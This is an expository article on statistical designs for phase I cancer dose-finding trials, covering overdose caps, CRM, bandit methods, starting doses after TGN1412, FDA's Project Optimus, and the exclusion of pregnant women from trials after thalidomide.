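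If four doses have a 5%, 20%, 45% and 70% chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), a 25% cap on that chance allows doses up to the second, and a 50% cap allows doses up to the third. The cap applies to each step separately.

A simple calculation illustrates how the cap affects speed. Suppose the doctors judge a dose only by the patients who have taken it, that every DLT rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first, and that a rate above 30% counts as an overdose. Before anyone takes the dose, the chance that it is an overdose is 70%, so a cap of 25% forbids it. Without a curve that links the doses, the trial could never try a new one. If the curve does allow a first group, three patients without a DLT bring the chance down to 24%. A cap of 10% would require six such patients, and one of 5% would require eight.

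One dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) slows the trial much more. After one DLT in six patients, when the 3+3 rule raises the dose, the chance of an overdose is still 33%. It falls below 25% only after one DLT in eight patients.

The cap can also stop the trial altogether. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* compared seven designs in 15 scenarios, including one that combined a two-parameter curve with a 25% cap. That design rarely selected the right dose, especially when the right dose was the lowest, probably because the cap ended trials early. In the calculation above, one DLT among the first three patients puts the chance of an overdose at 65%, above the 25% cap. If the lowest dose has a DLT rate of exactly 30%, at least one of the first three patients has a DLT 66% of the time, and the trial then stops without recommending that dose, even though it is the right one.

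*BE-BOIN* presents a design that compares the share of patients with dose-limiting toxicities at the current dose with two limits. It raises the dose if the share is below the lower limit and reduces it if the share is above the upper one. If the target is 30%, and doctors count 18% as too low and 42% as too high, the standard formula gives limits of about 24% and 36%. In simulated trials of about 76 patients, a version of the continual reassessment method (CRM) that raised doses more aggressively overdosed 3.9 more patients on average, yet it identified the maximum tolerated dose less often, in 52% of trials compared with 55%. When the highest dose was the right one, this version of CRM did better, identifying it in 87% of trials compared with 68%.

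Caution therefore doesn't always make the answer less accurate. It loses the most information when a drug is safer than the doctors feared, because a cautious trial is slow to find that out. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, warn that a trial that excludes doses on weaker evidence of harm can get stuck at a low dose and never test better ones.

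Some designers raise the cap as the trial goes on, because uncertainty is greatest at the start. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, point out that some of these methods can be incoherent, meaning that the trial may raise the dose just after a patient has a DLT. This can happen if the cap rises faster than the estimated risk.

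In June 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a proposal to use EWOC and imposed accelerated titration, a faster design related to 3+3. The decision led Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues to simulate both designs. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (2015) reports that accelerated titration performed poorly compared with three versions of EWOC.

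### Dose finding as a bandit problem

CRM is a greedy learner because it always gives the dose that currently looks best. Aziz and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, which picks each dose with a probability equal to its chance of being the MTD. If the data give the third dose a 50% chance of being the MTD and the fourth a 30% chance, three patients in ten receive the fourth.

They first studied a version that treats the doses as unrelated. They proved that the number of patients given a wrong dose grows only logarithmically with the number of patients in the trial, and that, in general, no design that does well on every drug can do better in the long run. But this guarantee has little value for a real trial. If the right dose has a 30% DLT rate, the main term of the bound for a dose with a 15% rate is about 16 × log n, where n is the number of patients in the trial. With 36 patients,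 that comes to 59, more patients than are in the trial.

Their practical versions use a curve, as CRM does. One of them, TS_A, also can't skip an untested dose on the way up or pick any dose that has more than an 80% chance of being more toxic than the MTD. The next table gives results for a drug with DLT rates of 5%, 12%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 50%, so the fourth dose is the right one. Each row comes from 2,000 simulated trials of 36 patients each.

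| Design | Trials that named the right dose | Trials that named a higher dose | Patients who received a higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 54% | 28% | 29% |
| Thompson sampling with a curve | 47% | 34% | 33% |
| TS_A | 44% | 39% | 16% |
| Thompson sampling, doses unrelated | 20% | 26% | 29% |

On this drug, the 3+3 rule selected the right dose in 29% of trials. By the formula above, the stricter rule would select the right dose in about 26% of trials and a higher dose in only 8%.

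TS_A gave the fewest patients an overdose during the trial but was the most likely to recommend one at the end. It probably had too few results from the fifth and sixth doses to estimate how toxic they were. The doctors' guesses were also close to the true rates for this drug, which helped CRM. TS_A beat CRM on five of the nine drugs, but averaged over all nine, it was right about two percentage points less often. It consistently gave fewer patients the more toxic doses.

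### Starting doses after TGN1412

A trial that starts too high can harm its first patients before there are data for any of these rules to use. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. The dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, a five-hundredth of the dose monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six men were seriously ill and several of their organs began to fail, though they all survived. The doctors had treated the men about ten minutes apart, too close together for them to use the first man's reaction to protect the others.

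The wide margin relied on the assumption that monkeys and people react alike. Later laboratory work found that in those monkeys, the immune cells that reacted violently in the men lack the drug's target, so no amount of further testing on the same monkeys would have revealed the danger.

A British government expert group recommended that trials of such drugs start instead at the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect, with a wait between dosing the first few people. European regulators adopted similar guidance in 2007. Researchers later gave the same antibody to volunteers, starting at a thousandth of the London dose and rising to about 7% of it, and saw no similar reaction.

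Because the starting doses are low, people with cancer may spend their time in the trial on a dose too small to help. In 2016, Haleh Saber and other FDA scientists reviewed drugs that activate the immune system and found that for 44% of the antibodies, the first dose was at least a hundred times lower than doses patients later received safely. A trial that doubles the dose at each step needs seven steps to make up a factor of a hundred. With three patients per dose and a 28-day wait before each increase, 21 patients receive less than the useful dose, over more than six months.

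The same reviewers found that starting doses based on the usual animal toxicity tests would have been unsafe for several of the antibodies. In 2017 they examined 17 drugs that bind to immune cells and cancer cells at once. A first dose that produced 10% to 30% of the drug's full activity in laboratory tests would have been acceptable, while doses derived from animal toxicity were close to or above the highest doses patients could tolerate. A better laboratory test can therefore shorten the process of raising the dose, by giving doctors information they would otherwise have to get from patients.

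A trial can also move faster through the lowest doses by using accelerated titration, which usually treats one patient at each dose until side effects appear. The seven steps would then take 7 patients instead of 21. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, found that 42% of 84 first trials of targeted cancer drugs used this method. The trials that used it tested a median of eight doses, compared with six in trials that used 3+3.

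### Whether a lower dose works as well

Even a trial that finds the MTD exactly may not show whether a lower dose would work about as well, which is more useful to know. Many newer cancer drugs block a particular molecule in the tumour. Once nearly all of these molecules are blocked, a higher dose adds side effects but little benefit. Some drugs have no MTD within the range tested. In the trials from 2020 to 2022, 48% of dose escalations never reached one.

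Researchers searching for the highest tolerable dose learn little about lower doses, because they move on from each one as soon as it looks safe. If a dose shrinks tumours in 40% of patients, there is a 22% chance that none of the three patients who receive it will respond. Later trials rarely fill the gap. Manski (2023) points out in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* that they usually compare a single dose with a placebo or an existing treatment.

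Suppose the cancer returns in 50% of patients on a placebo and 30% on the full dose, and that severe side effects rise from 5% to 25%. If benefit and harm never fall as the dose rises, half the dose would lead to a recurrence rate between 30% and 50% and a side-effect rate between 5% and 25%. A trial that compares only the placebo and the full dose can't narrow these ranges, however many patients join. Its results would be the same whether half the dose gave the full benefit with hardly any side effects or all the side effects with no benefit. Manski cites modelling that suggests the doses in some immunotherapy trials could be at least halved without making the treatment less effective, but confirming this requires giving patients the lower dose.

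Mark Ratain, a cancer pharmacologist at the University of Chicago, told Precision Oncology News (*FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*) that regulators had "basically" given oncology "a pass" on this question. They wanted new drugs quickly and believed that more was better. Companies then had to look for better doses after approval. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* reports that the FDA required such studies for 29 of the 165 cancer drugs it approved between 2012 and 2022, and that the studies took about five years. Ceritinib is among the drugs whose dose changed after approval, according to *TODO*, a paper on multi-dose trials.

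In 2021 the FDA began Project Optimus to change how companies choose doses. Its final guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), recommends that companies compare several doses before approval, preferably in a randomised trial. The FDA also asks them to consider lasting mild side effects as well as severe early ones, since patients may take a targeted drug for years. It prefers these comparisons before approval because afterwards many more people would receive a poor dose, and a trial of other doses would be harder to complete. The guidance is not binding and doesn't cover the choice of starting dose, although the FDA can halt a trial if the company hasn't adequately justified the dose.

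In a phase II trial of tarlatamab, a lung-cancer drug, tumours shrank in 40% of patients on 10 mg and 32% on 100 mg, and the company went on with the lower dose. Parth Desai of Fox Chase Cancer Center said at a workshop covered by OncLive that such comparisons usually need 20 to 30 patients per dose. Groups that small are only enough to detect a large difference. With 30 patients per group and response rates close to those in the tarlatamab trial, the margin of error on the difference is about 24 percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a true difference of 8 points would take about 560 patients per group. The FDA doesn't require proof that one dose is better or that the two are equivalent, so a company may choose a lower dose that works somewhat less well.

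*Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* reports that fewer than 20% of early cancer-trial protocols had a formal plan for optimising the dose in 2021, and that most did by 2024. Chiuzan said that phase I trials are now growing to hundreds of patients because they add extra groups at promising doses.

The statistical guidance lags behind. In January 2026 the FDA published a draft on Bayesian methods, which update prior beliefs with data, as CRM does. Mukherjee (2026) notes in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* that the draft's section on cancer doses mostly describes designs that measure only toxicity and so can't identify the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm. The draft mentions designs that track both but doesn't explain how to judge them. Many such methods exist. In *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical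 Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) collected 722 papers on the design of early cancer trials, about 68% of which propose a new design or extend an old one.

Aziz and colleagues simulated 60-patient trials to test designs that use data on both benefit and toxicity to find the smallest dose with the full benefit and acceptable toxicity. The benefit levelled off at a reasonably safe dose in six scenarios, and in five of those their capped bandit design identified the best dose more often than an established method. It also gave fewer patients doses above the toxicity limit.

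Manski objects to the FDA's aim itself. The agency's draft guidance described the best dose as one that could give the desired effect "while minimizing toxicity", and the final guidance keeps nearly the same wording. If benefit and harm both rise with the dose, no dose gives both the most benefit and the least harm, so someone has to decide how much harm a given benefit is worth.

### The patient in the trial and the patients after it

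Hall and colleagues distinguish two aims of a dose-finding trial. The scientific aim is to find a good dose for future patients, and the ethical aim is to protect participants from excessive toxicity and from doses too weak to help them.

The case for putting present patients first is that they are ill, often have no other treatment left, and join the trial hoping to benefit. A doctor who gave one of them a dose that looked wrong, to learn more about it, would be using that patient for the sake of others. Consent is a weak answer to this objection, because nobody can tell the first patient at a new dose how likely serious harm is. Greedy designs such as CRM fit this view because they give each patient the dose that currently looks best.

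But this view doesn't always favour caution. For someone with a fast-growing tumour, a dose too small to work is also harmful. A patient who understands this may reasonably prefer a higher dose than the safety rule allows, and the rule then protects them from a risk they would accept.

A rule that protects the few dozen people in a trial can move harm to later patients, and thousands of them may receive the recommended dose. In the example in the last table, about 10 of the 36 patients have a DLT under CRM and about 8 under TS_A, so TS_A, the more cautious design, prevents about two DLTs during the trial. But TS_A recommends too high a dose more often, which would lead to about 24 more DLTs for every thousand later patients who took the recommended dose. This example covers only one invented drug, and later trials would catch some of the errors.

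Future patients' interests don't justify every risk, however. Doctors could learn the whole toxicity curve fastest by giving many patients doses they expected to be too high, but hardly anyone would defend that. Most designs compromise by looking for the best dose within a safety cap. Hall and colleagues propose replacing the cap with a single score for each dose, based on how doctors weigh uncertain gains and losses relative to an acceptable outcome. In simulations, their method was better at finding the best dose when the candidate doses were close to the limits of acceptable benefit and harm. Doctors still have to decide how much to weigh each kind of outcome.

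Raising the dose slowly mostly delays what the trial learns, because a dose that seems too risky today can be tested next month. But people who join early may die before the trial reaches higher doses. Once the trial ends, a recommended dose that is too high is more likely to be corrected than one that is too low. Later patients have side effects from the high dose, their doctors report them, and a new trial can test a lower dose, as happened with ceritinib. If the recommended dose is too low, the drug may fail in later trials and the company may abandon it. Nobody then takes the higher dose, and the results look the same as those of a drug that could not have worked at any dose.

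## Why giving every patient the best-known dose can miss the right one

The continual reassessment method (CRM) gives each patient the dose that currently looks closest to the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), and its supporters often treat this as an ethical requirement. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, argue that each patient should get the dose doctors would have recommended if the trial had ended just before that patient joined. Shu and O'Quigley wrote in 2008 that optimising a design for anything else was "not acceptable".

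Giving every patient the dose that currently looks best can rule out doses that a safety rule would allow. If the second dose looks best, nobody can be given the third, even if the third is probably safe and doctors know little about it. In *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011) call designs that follow this rule "best intention" designs and warn that they can go badly wrong.

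Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010), in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*, prove that a trial that gives every patient the best-known dose may never find the right one, no matter how many patients join.

### Two drugs that differ at one dose

The theorem assumes that a trial has a finite number of doses and that doctors know only that the rate of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) rises with the dose. No design is then certain to settle on the MTD for every possible toxicity curve. If a design always gives the estimated MTD, the doses it gives settle on the MTD whenever its estimates do. Such a design therefore can't provide a consistent estimator, meaning one that settles on the true answer as the data grow without limit.

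Two invented drugs show why. The target DLT rate is 20%.

| | First dose | Second dose | Third dose | Right dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 5% | 15% | 40% | Second |
| Drug B | 5% | 15% | 22% | Third |

The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose some design is certain to settle on the right dose for every drug. With drug A, it must settle on the second dose. There is then some patient, number n, such that with positive probability everyone from patient n onwards gets the second dose.
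2. The first n − 1 patients can produce only a finite number of different records, because each gets one of three doses and either has a DLT or doesn't. At least one of these records must have a positive probability with drug A and also leave a positive probability that the trial stays on the second dose forever.
3. The same record can occur with drug B. Only results at the third dose have different probabilities, and none of those probabilities is zero.
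4. After that record, the trial gets results only from the second dose for as long as it stays there. That dose has a DLT rate of 15% with both drugs, so the probability of staying forever is the same for both.
5. With drug B, the trial therefore has a positive probability of giving the second dose forever, although the third is right. This contradicts the first step.

The later part of the proof is the two-worlds argument, because results at the second dose can't show which drug the patients are taking. But the trial had a chance to tell the drugs apart earlier, at the third dose. If three patients try that dose, at least two of them have DLTs 35% of the time with drug A and 12% of the time with drug B. A few dozen more patients at the third dose would usually show which drug it is, but the rule assigns them all to the second dose.

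The journal version, *The treatment versus experimentation dilemma in dose finding studies* (2011), calls the goal of giving everyone the true MTD from some point on "infeasible" in its abstract, unless one makes very strong assumptions about the curve. The theorem doesn't give the probability of failure, which could be tiny for a particular design and drug.

### How often a trial gets stuck

Cheung (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, works out an example in which it is large. The trial treats two patients at a time, targets a DLT rate of 20%, and estimates each dose's rate without a model, assuming only that rates don't fall as the dose rises. The first two patients get the lowest dose, and neither has a DLT. The next two get the second dose, and one has a DLT, so the estimated rate there is 50% and the trial returns to the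 lowest dose.

It then stays at the lowest dose even if nobody has another DLT, because no result there can bring the estimate for the second dose below 50%. If the second dose is the right one, with a true DLT rate of 20%, at least one of its first two patients has a DLT with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. More than a third of such trials therefore stay at too low a dose. This result was unwelcome because statisticians had dropped the model to avoid bias from a wrong curve.

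Fedorov and colleagues found a similar problem when researchers can choose any dose in a range. In one simulation, the average response rose in a straight line with the dose, and the best dose was in the middle of the range. After each result, the design re-estimated the line and gave the next patient the dose that looked best. When the trial began with only one patient at each end of the range, 1.9% of runs were stuck at one end after 100 patients, and 1.8% after 400.

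A few unlucky early results can make the line look almost flat or give it the wrong slope, which sends the next patients to an extreme dose. Repeating that dose gives no information about the slope. When the response rose and then fell with dose, and the goal was to find the peak, 11.3% of runs were stuck after 100 patients and 10.9% after 400. Starting with 12 patients instead of 3 reduced these figures to 1.8% and 1.5%. Some planned exploration at the start therefore prevents most of these failures, while adding patients later barely helps.

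### What a fitted curve can guarantee

CRM usually escapes Cheung's trap because it fits one curve to all the doses. A long run of patients without DLTs at the lowest dose also lowers the estimated DLT risk at the second, so the trial moves up again. Supporters of CRM can therefore respond to the theorem by arguing that doctors do know something about the curve.

Shen and O'Quigley proved in 1996 that CRM settles on the right dose under a condition that O'Quigley and Conaway restate. For each dose, the version of the model that gives the true DLT rate at that dose must also give the true MTD the DLT rate closest to the target.

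Suppose the doctors guess DLT rates of 10%, 20% and 35% for the three doses, and the model raises all three guesses to the same power. If the trial stays on the second dose, where the true rate is 15%, the power approaches 1.18. The model then estimates a rate of 29% for the third dose, so the second looks closer to 20%. This is correct for drug A. With drug B, the third dose's true rate is only 22%, but the doctors never learn this because the trial stays on the second dose.

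If the early results instead keep the trial on drug B's third dose, the power approaches 1.44 and the third dose goes on looking best. Early luck therefore decides where the trial settles. A slightly different guess for the third dose changes the outcome for both drugs:

| Guess for the third dose | Drug A (second dose is right) | Drug B (third dose is right) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Settles on the second dose | Settles on the second or the third |
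| 30% | Keeps switching between the second and third | Settles on the third |

In the bottom left case, about 3% of patients would get the third dose in the long run. By the theorem, no set of guesses can work for every drug, and doctors can't check the condition in advance because it depends on the true rates. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2018) reports that most of the toxicity curves Oron and others generated at random failed the conditions for convergence to the MTD.

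A more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem. O'Quigley and Conaway point out that once all patients get the same dose, the trial can reveal only the DLT rate at that dose. In a two-parameter model, infinitely many curves fit that one rate. They therefore recommend a one-parameter model for such trials. Azriel and colleagues conclude instead that the best-estimate rule may be undesirable even when doctors have a good two-parameter model.

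Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Cheung describes one under which the trial will eventually give only doses whose DLT rates are within a fixed distance of the target. Researchers can adjust CRM to achieve any chosen distance. With a target of 20% and a distance of 6 percentage points, the trial must settle on the second dose for drug A, but may settle on the second or third for drug B, since their rates of 15% and 22% are both close enough to the target.

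Recent work still relies on such guarantees. *BOIN Designs for Dose Escalation With Selected Dose Combinations* (2026) presents designs for drug combinations. The designs eventually settle on a combination within a tolerance interval if one exists, and otherwise on combinations just outside it. *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (2024) uses consistency conditions to choose the initial guesses when doctors don't know the full order of toxicity.

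If only toxicity matters, choosing a dose with a 15% toxicity rate instead of 22% is a small error, and the weaker guarantee makes the theorem matter much less in practice. But the third dose may also shrink more tumours, which these designs don't measure.

### Giving some patients the second-best dose

The theorem rules out settling on one dose, but a trial can still find the MTD if it keeps testing two. Mukerjee proposed such a method in 1981, and Azriel and colleagues adapted it to trials with a few fixed doses. It estimates the DLT rate at each dose from the data, and averages neighbouring doses if their observed rates fall as the dose rises. It then treats patients in pairs:

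1. If one dose has an estimated rate below the target and the next has one above it, one patient gets each dose.
2. If every estimate is below the target, both patients get the highest dose. If every estimate is above it, both get the lowest.
3. At the end, the trial compares the target with the midpoint between the two estimates. It names the lower dose if the target is at or below the midpoint, and the higher dose otherwise.

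With drug A, the rates on either side of the target are 15% and 40%. The target is below their midpoint of 27.5%, so the second dose is right. With drug B, the rates are 15% and 22%, and the target is above their midpoint of 18.5%, so the third dose is right. The trial keeps collecting data on both doses, so its estimates approach these values. It also can't stay on the wrong pair. If it kept giving drug B's first and second doses, their estimates would approach 5% and 15%, both below the target, and the trial would move up. Azriel and colleagues prove that the method finds the MTD for every increasing curve.

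The drawback is that half the patients usually get the second-best dose, even after results from thousands of patients have shown which dose is better. Azriel and colleagues use a randomised design to give fewer patients the second-best dose. The k-th time the same two doses are on either side of the target, the design assigns the dose that looks second-best with probability 1/k and the estimated MTD otherwise. The average number of patients given the dose that looked second-best at the time is about 5 after 100 such choices, between 7 and 8 after 1,000, and about 14 after a million.

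These numbers grow without limit, so the trial keeps collecting data on both doses, but the probability that the next patient gets the true MTD approaches 1. The method would fail if the probability of a second choice fell faster, for example as 1/k², because the expected number of second choices would never exceed 1.7 and the trial could settle on the wrong dose after a few misleading results.

O'Quigley and Conaway also describe a version of CRM that chooses at random between the doses just above and just below the target, so that the trial can estimate a second unknown in the model. In the long run, the task is to tell which of two DLT rates is closer to the target, and *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) shows that dividing patients unevenly between the two doses can make this more accurate in very large samples. For drug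 B, the standard formula would give the third dose to about 54% of patients, so an equal split loses very little accuracy.

### Six doses and 50 patients

Azriel and colleagues compared the designs on two dose-toxicity curves, running 10,000 simulated trials for each setting. One curve was nearly flat, with DLT rates of 10%, 13%, 15%, 17%, 25% and 30%. The other was steep, with rates of 7%, 11%, 23%, 43%, 84% and 98%. Their randomised designs started with nearly equal chances for the two doses, because the 1/k rule learns too slowly in small trials. The table gives results after 50 patients and includes the randomised design that kept these chances close to equal for longest.

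| Curve and target | Right dose named: CRM | Mukerjee | Randomised | Patients on the right dose: CRM | Mukerjee | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 20% | 26.9% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 21.4% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Flat, 22% | 26.3% | 32.5% | 31.7% | 21.6% | 26.9% | 26.3% |
| Steep, 20% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 58.8% | 43.7% | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Steep, 30% | 65.2% | 63.5% | 65.5% | 51.2% | 37.1% | 42.3% |

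On the flat curve with a target of 20%, the fourth dose is right by the usual definition, although the discussion paper's text names the third. CRM did worse there on both measures. Its model assumes a steeper curve, so extrapolating from the results at one dose gives misleading estimates for the others. But mistakes do less harm on a flat curve. A trial that picks the third dose instead of the fourth picks one with a DLT rate of 15% instead of 17%.

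On the steep curve with a target of 30%, CRM identified the right dose slightly more often than Mukerjee's design. About 26 of the 50 patients received that dose under CRM, compared with 19 under Mukerjee's design, so a patient choosing between the two trials would reasonably prefer CRM.

A third consistent method, which Ivanova and others proposed in 2003, identified the right dose 69.5% of the time in this setting, more often than either of the other two, and gave that dose to 46% of patients. It raises or lowers the dose based on both the overall estimate and the last few results. In much longer trials, of up to 500 patients, Ivanova's and Mukerjee's methods were the most accurate overall. CRM was comparably accurate only on the steep curve with a target of 20%, where the drug met a condition that researchers think is enough for CRM to converge.

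### Whether this matters in a trial of thirty patients

Most first trials of cancer drugs end long before these long-run differences appear. Even without the best-estimate rule, thirty yes-or-no results can't reliably separate DLT rates of 15% and 22%. A defender of CRM can therefore argue that the theorem describes a failure that would appear only in trials larger than anyone runs.

O'Quigley and Conaway have good evidence for this view. O'Quigley and others compared CRM with an imaginary trial in which researchers know which doses would have caused a DLT in each patient. No real trial can collect this information, because each patient gets only one dose. In the cases they studied, CRM found the MTD only slightly less often than the imaginary trial, so the missing results made little difference to the final choice.

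Oron and Hoff also found similar success rates. They compared CRM with an interval design, which repeats a dose as long as its observed DLT rate is close to the target, and with an up-and-down design, which uses only the latest results. With six doses, a target of 30% and 32 patients, CRM chose the right dose in 52% of trials and the other two designs in 54%, averaged over six drugs. On this measure, small trials lose little by following the best-estimate rule.

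But the number of patients who got the right dose varied far more from trial to trial under the best-estimate rule. For one simulated drug, CRM gave the MTD to an average of about 8.5 of the 15 pairs of patients that followed the first pair. The most common number was 11, but in 14% of trials two pairs or fewer got it. For another drug, the trials started at the right dose, but in about a fifth of them CRM left it immediately and never returned.

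Oron and Hoff then kept the same 32 simulated patients and changed only the order in which they joined. The results varied almost as much as before. If the few patients who are most sensitive to the drug join first, the trial can move to a low dose and stay there, so later patients' results have little chance to correct the mistake. This is a smaller-scale version of how a trial in the theorem gets stuck.

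They also ran 2,000 trials with 25 patients and seven doses, each with a different random toxicity curve:

| Share of trials that | CRM | Interval design | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the MTD | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Gave at least half of patients the MTD | 43% | 40% | 12% |
| Gave fewer patients the MTD than an even split over the doses would | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Had more than 9 DLTs | 5% | 10% | 3% |

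The last three rows leave out the first patient. CRM and the interval design had many more very good trials than the up-and-down design, and about twice as many very poor ones. For someone deciding whether to join a trial, the average is what counts, and CRM's is good. The variation matters more to the doctors running a single trial, because they can't tell from the data which kind of trial they have. Aziz and colleagues found large variation too. For the drug in the last table of the previous section, CRM gave the right dose to 30% of patients on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Their cautious bandit design averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

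In simulations by Oron and Hoff, about half of CRM trials had given the same dose to five pairs of patients in a row by the eighth pair, whatever the drug. These trials were no more likely than the others to find the right dose. Yet doctors may take it as a good sign when a trial stays on one dose, and some researchers have proposed stopping a trial at that point.

Real trials can go wrong in similar ways. In one that Oron and Hoff describe, six patients took the third of six doses without a DLT, and CRM assigned the next group straight to the sixth. Three of the four patients at the sixth dose had DLTs, as did five of six at the fourth and three of the next six at the third. The doctors recommended the third dose. By then the model's estimate of the best dose was the second, which nobody in the trial had taken.

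In another trial, 16 patients had no DLTs at the first four of 15 doses, and the doctors skipped to the seventh. Both of the next two patients had DLTs, yet the model recommended going up to the ninth because the initial guesses had put the MTD at the tenth. The researchers paused the trial and replaced the model. Rules against skipping doses, which most designs now include, would have prevented the jumps in both trials, but they wouldn't return a trial to a dose it had left too soon.

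### Counting the patients who come later

Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications*, choose doses to minimize a total loss rather than follow the best-estimate rule. The loss sums how far each patient's dose is from the MTD, plus a penalty for error in the final recommendation. A dose that is slightly worse for the next patient can reduce the total if its result leads to better doses for later patients.

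Finding the exact minimum expected total loss would mean planning for every possible sequence of later results. The main method instead simulates the rest of the trial for each dose it might give next, assuming that later doses will be chosen by escalation with overdose control (EWOC). It then picks the dose with the lowest expected total loss. On a desktop computer at the time, simulating one trial of 24 patients took 49 minutes.

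A simpler version took 0.4 seconds. It takes a weighted average of the dose that EWOC would give and the dose that would reveal most about the slope of the toxicity curve. At the start, the informative dose has a weight of about 12%, so if EWOC would give 250 mg and the informative dose is 350 mg, the patient gets about 262 mg. The weight falls slightly as uncertainty about the MTD shrinks.

Bartroff and Lai simulated 2,000 trials modelled on a real study of the cancer drug 5-fluorouracil. In their loss function, they weighted an overdose three times as heavily as an underdose of the same size.

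| Design | Total loss | Error in the final estimate | Patients above the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 0.81 | 0.126 | 29% |
| Simple mixture | 0.92 | 0.128 | 23% |
| EWOC | 1.13 | 0.138 | 20% |
| CRM | 1.65 | 0.118 | 63% |

The new designs reduced the total loss by 19% to 28% compared with EWOC and gave more accurate final estimates. CRM had the most accurate final estimate but gave most patients an overdose. The simulations somewhat favoured the new designs, because the simulated drugs came from the same range of possibilities that the designs assumed, and performance was measured by the loss they were built to minimise.

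Bartroff and Lai's later design, in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011), looks only one patient ahead. It chooses the dose that minimises the present patient's expected loss plus a multiple of the next patient's expected loss. The multiple, which can be greater than 1, reflects how much the doctors value information for future patients.

In 10,000 simulated trials with a multiple of 4, an average of 27% of patients got a dose above the MTD, compared with 37% under a version of EWOC that raises its cap during the trial. The final estimate was also slightly more accurate. Learning more early in a trial can therefore protect patients in that trial as well as those who come later.

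But after about one patient in seven, the design raised the dose after a DLT or lowered it when there had been none. Doctors may find it hard to justify a higher dose to someone who knows that the last patient was seriously harmed. The simulations also included a drug with a low MTD and a flat toxicity curve. With a smaller multiple, the design gave 89% of patients too high a dose of this drug, although only 36% had DLTs, close to the target of 33%.

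### Moving up and down without a model

Up-and-down designs are much simpler. In the version Oron and Hoff used for pairs of patients, the trial moves up one dose if neither patient has a DLT and down one dose otherwise. The chances of moving up and down are equal when (1 − p)² = ½, which gives a DLT rate p of about 29%. Most patients therefore receive doses with DLT rates near 29%.

Researchers developed these designs in the 1940s for studies of the senses and tests of explosives, and anaesthetists still use them widely. In *Up-and-Down*, Oron and Flournoy (2024) report new simulations in which these designs compare very well with CRM and interval designs, particularly in how little their results depend on chance and the shape of the curve. Oron and Flournoy have long advocated up-and-down designs, but their finding agrees with the earlier comparison by Oron and Hoff, in which the simple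 design identified the MTD about as often as the others.

Since an up-and-down trial never settles on one dose, it keeps producing results from the doses around the target, and the theorem doesn't prevent its final estimate from being consistent. The ethical objection is that most of the earlier results aren't used to choose the next dose. Even if 10 of 20 patients have had DLTs at the fourth dose, the next pair gets that dose whenever two patients in a row do well at the third. Ivanova's method uses more of the data, because it moves up only if the overall estimate for the current dose is also below the target. However, it doesn't check the estimate for the next dose up.

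Under the best-estimate rule, doctors give up results from the doses next to the one that currently looks best. In a trial of thirty patients, this usually has little effect on which dose they recommend, but an unlucky start can keep most patients on the wrong dose. If the trial stays at that dose, treating more patients can't reveal the error. Giving a few patients the neighbouring dose would supply the missing results, at some risk to those patients. The FDA now recommends randomised comparisons of several doses before approval, which can also supply those results if the company includes the right dose.

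## Medicines that were not tested in pregnancy

Hardly anyone can get a new drug outside its phase I trial, so the trial's dose rules limit nearly all exposure to it. Once a drug is on sale, people who are excluded from trials can still take it. *Should We Do Randomized Trials during Pregnancy?* reports that 94% of pregnant people use medicines, with an average of three to five different drugs each. Few of those drugs have been in a trial that included pregnant women.

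### Thalidomide and the rule that followed

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in Germany in 1957, and companies promoted it as a treatment for morning sickness. Thousands of pregnant women took it. Miscarriages and birth defects rose sharply, but it was not clear until mid-1961 that the drug was the cause, as *Development of A Machine Learning Algorithm to Classify Drugs* recounts. According to Clinical Leader's *The Tumultuous History Of Women's Involvement In Clinical Research*, thousands of babies had severe deformities or died early.

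Most of these women took an ordinary medicine outside a trial, and nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy. If a drug damages one exposed baby in five, a trial with 20 exposed pregnancies has a 99% chance of producing at least one damaged baby. The trial would harm about four babies on average. That is terrible, but far more are harmed when thousands of women take the drug before anyone notices the damage.

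American regulators, who had never approved thalidomide, responded by restricting trials. In 1977 the FDA recommended that companies leave any "premenopausal female capable of becoming pregnant" out of phase I and early phase II trials. These women could join once animal studies of reproduction were complete and there was some evidence that the drug worked. FDA's *Executive Summary--Gender Studies in Product Development* gives three reasons: thalidomide and another drug, DES, had caused birth defects, early trials often began before the animal studies were finished, and those trials offered participants no clear medical benefit.

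The recommendation covered women who used contraception or had no intention of becoming pregnant, but made an exception for women with life-threatening diseases. It did not apply to later trials, but women's health groups said that it discouraged companies from enrolling women in those too.

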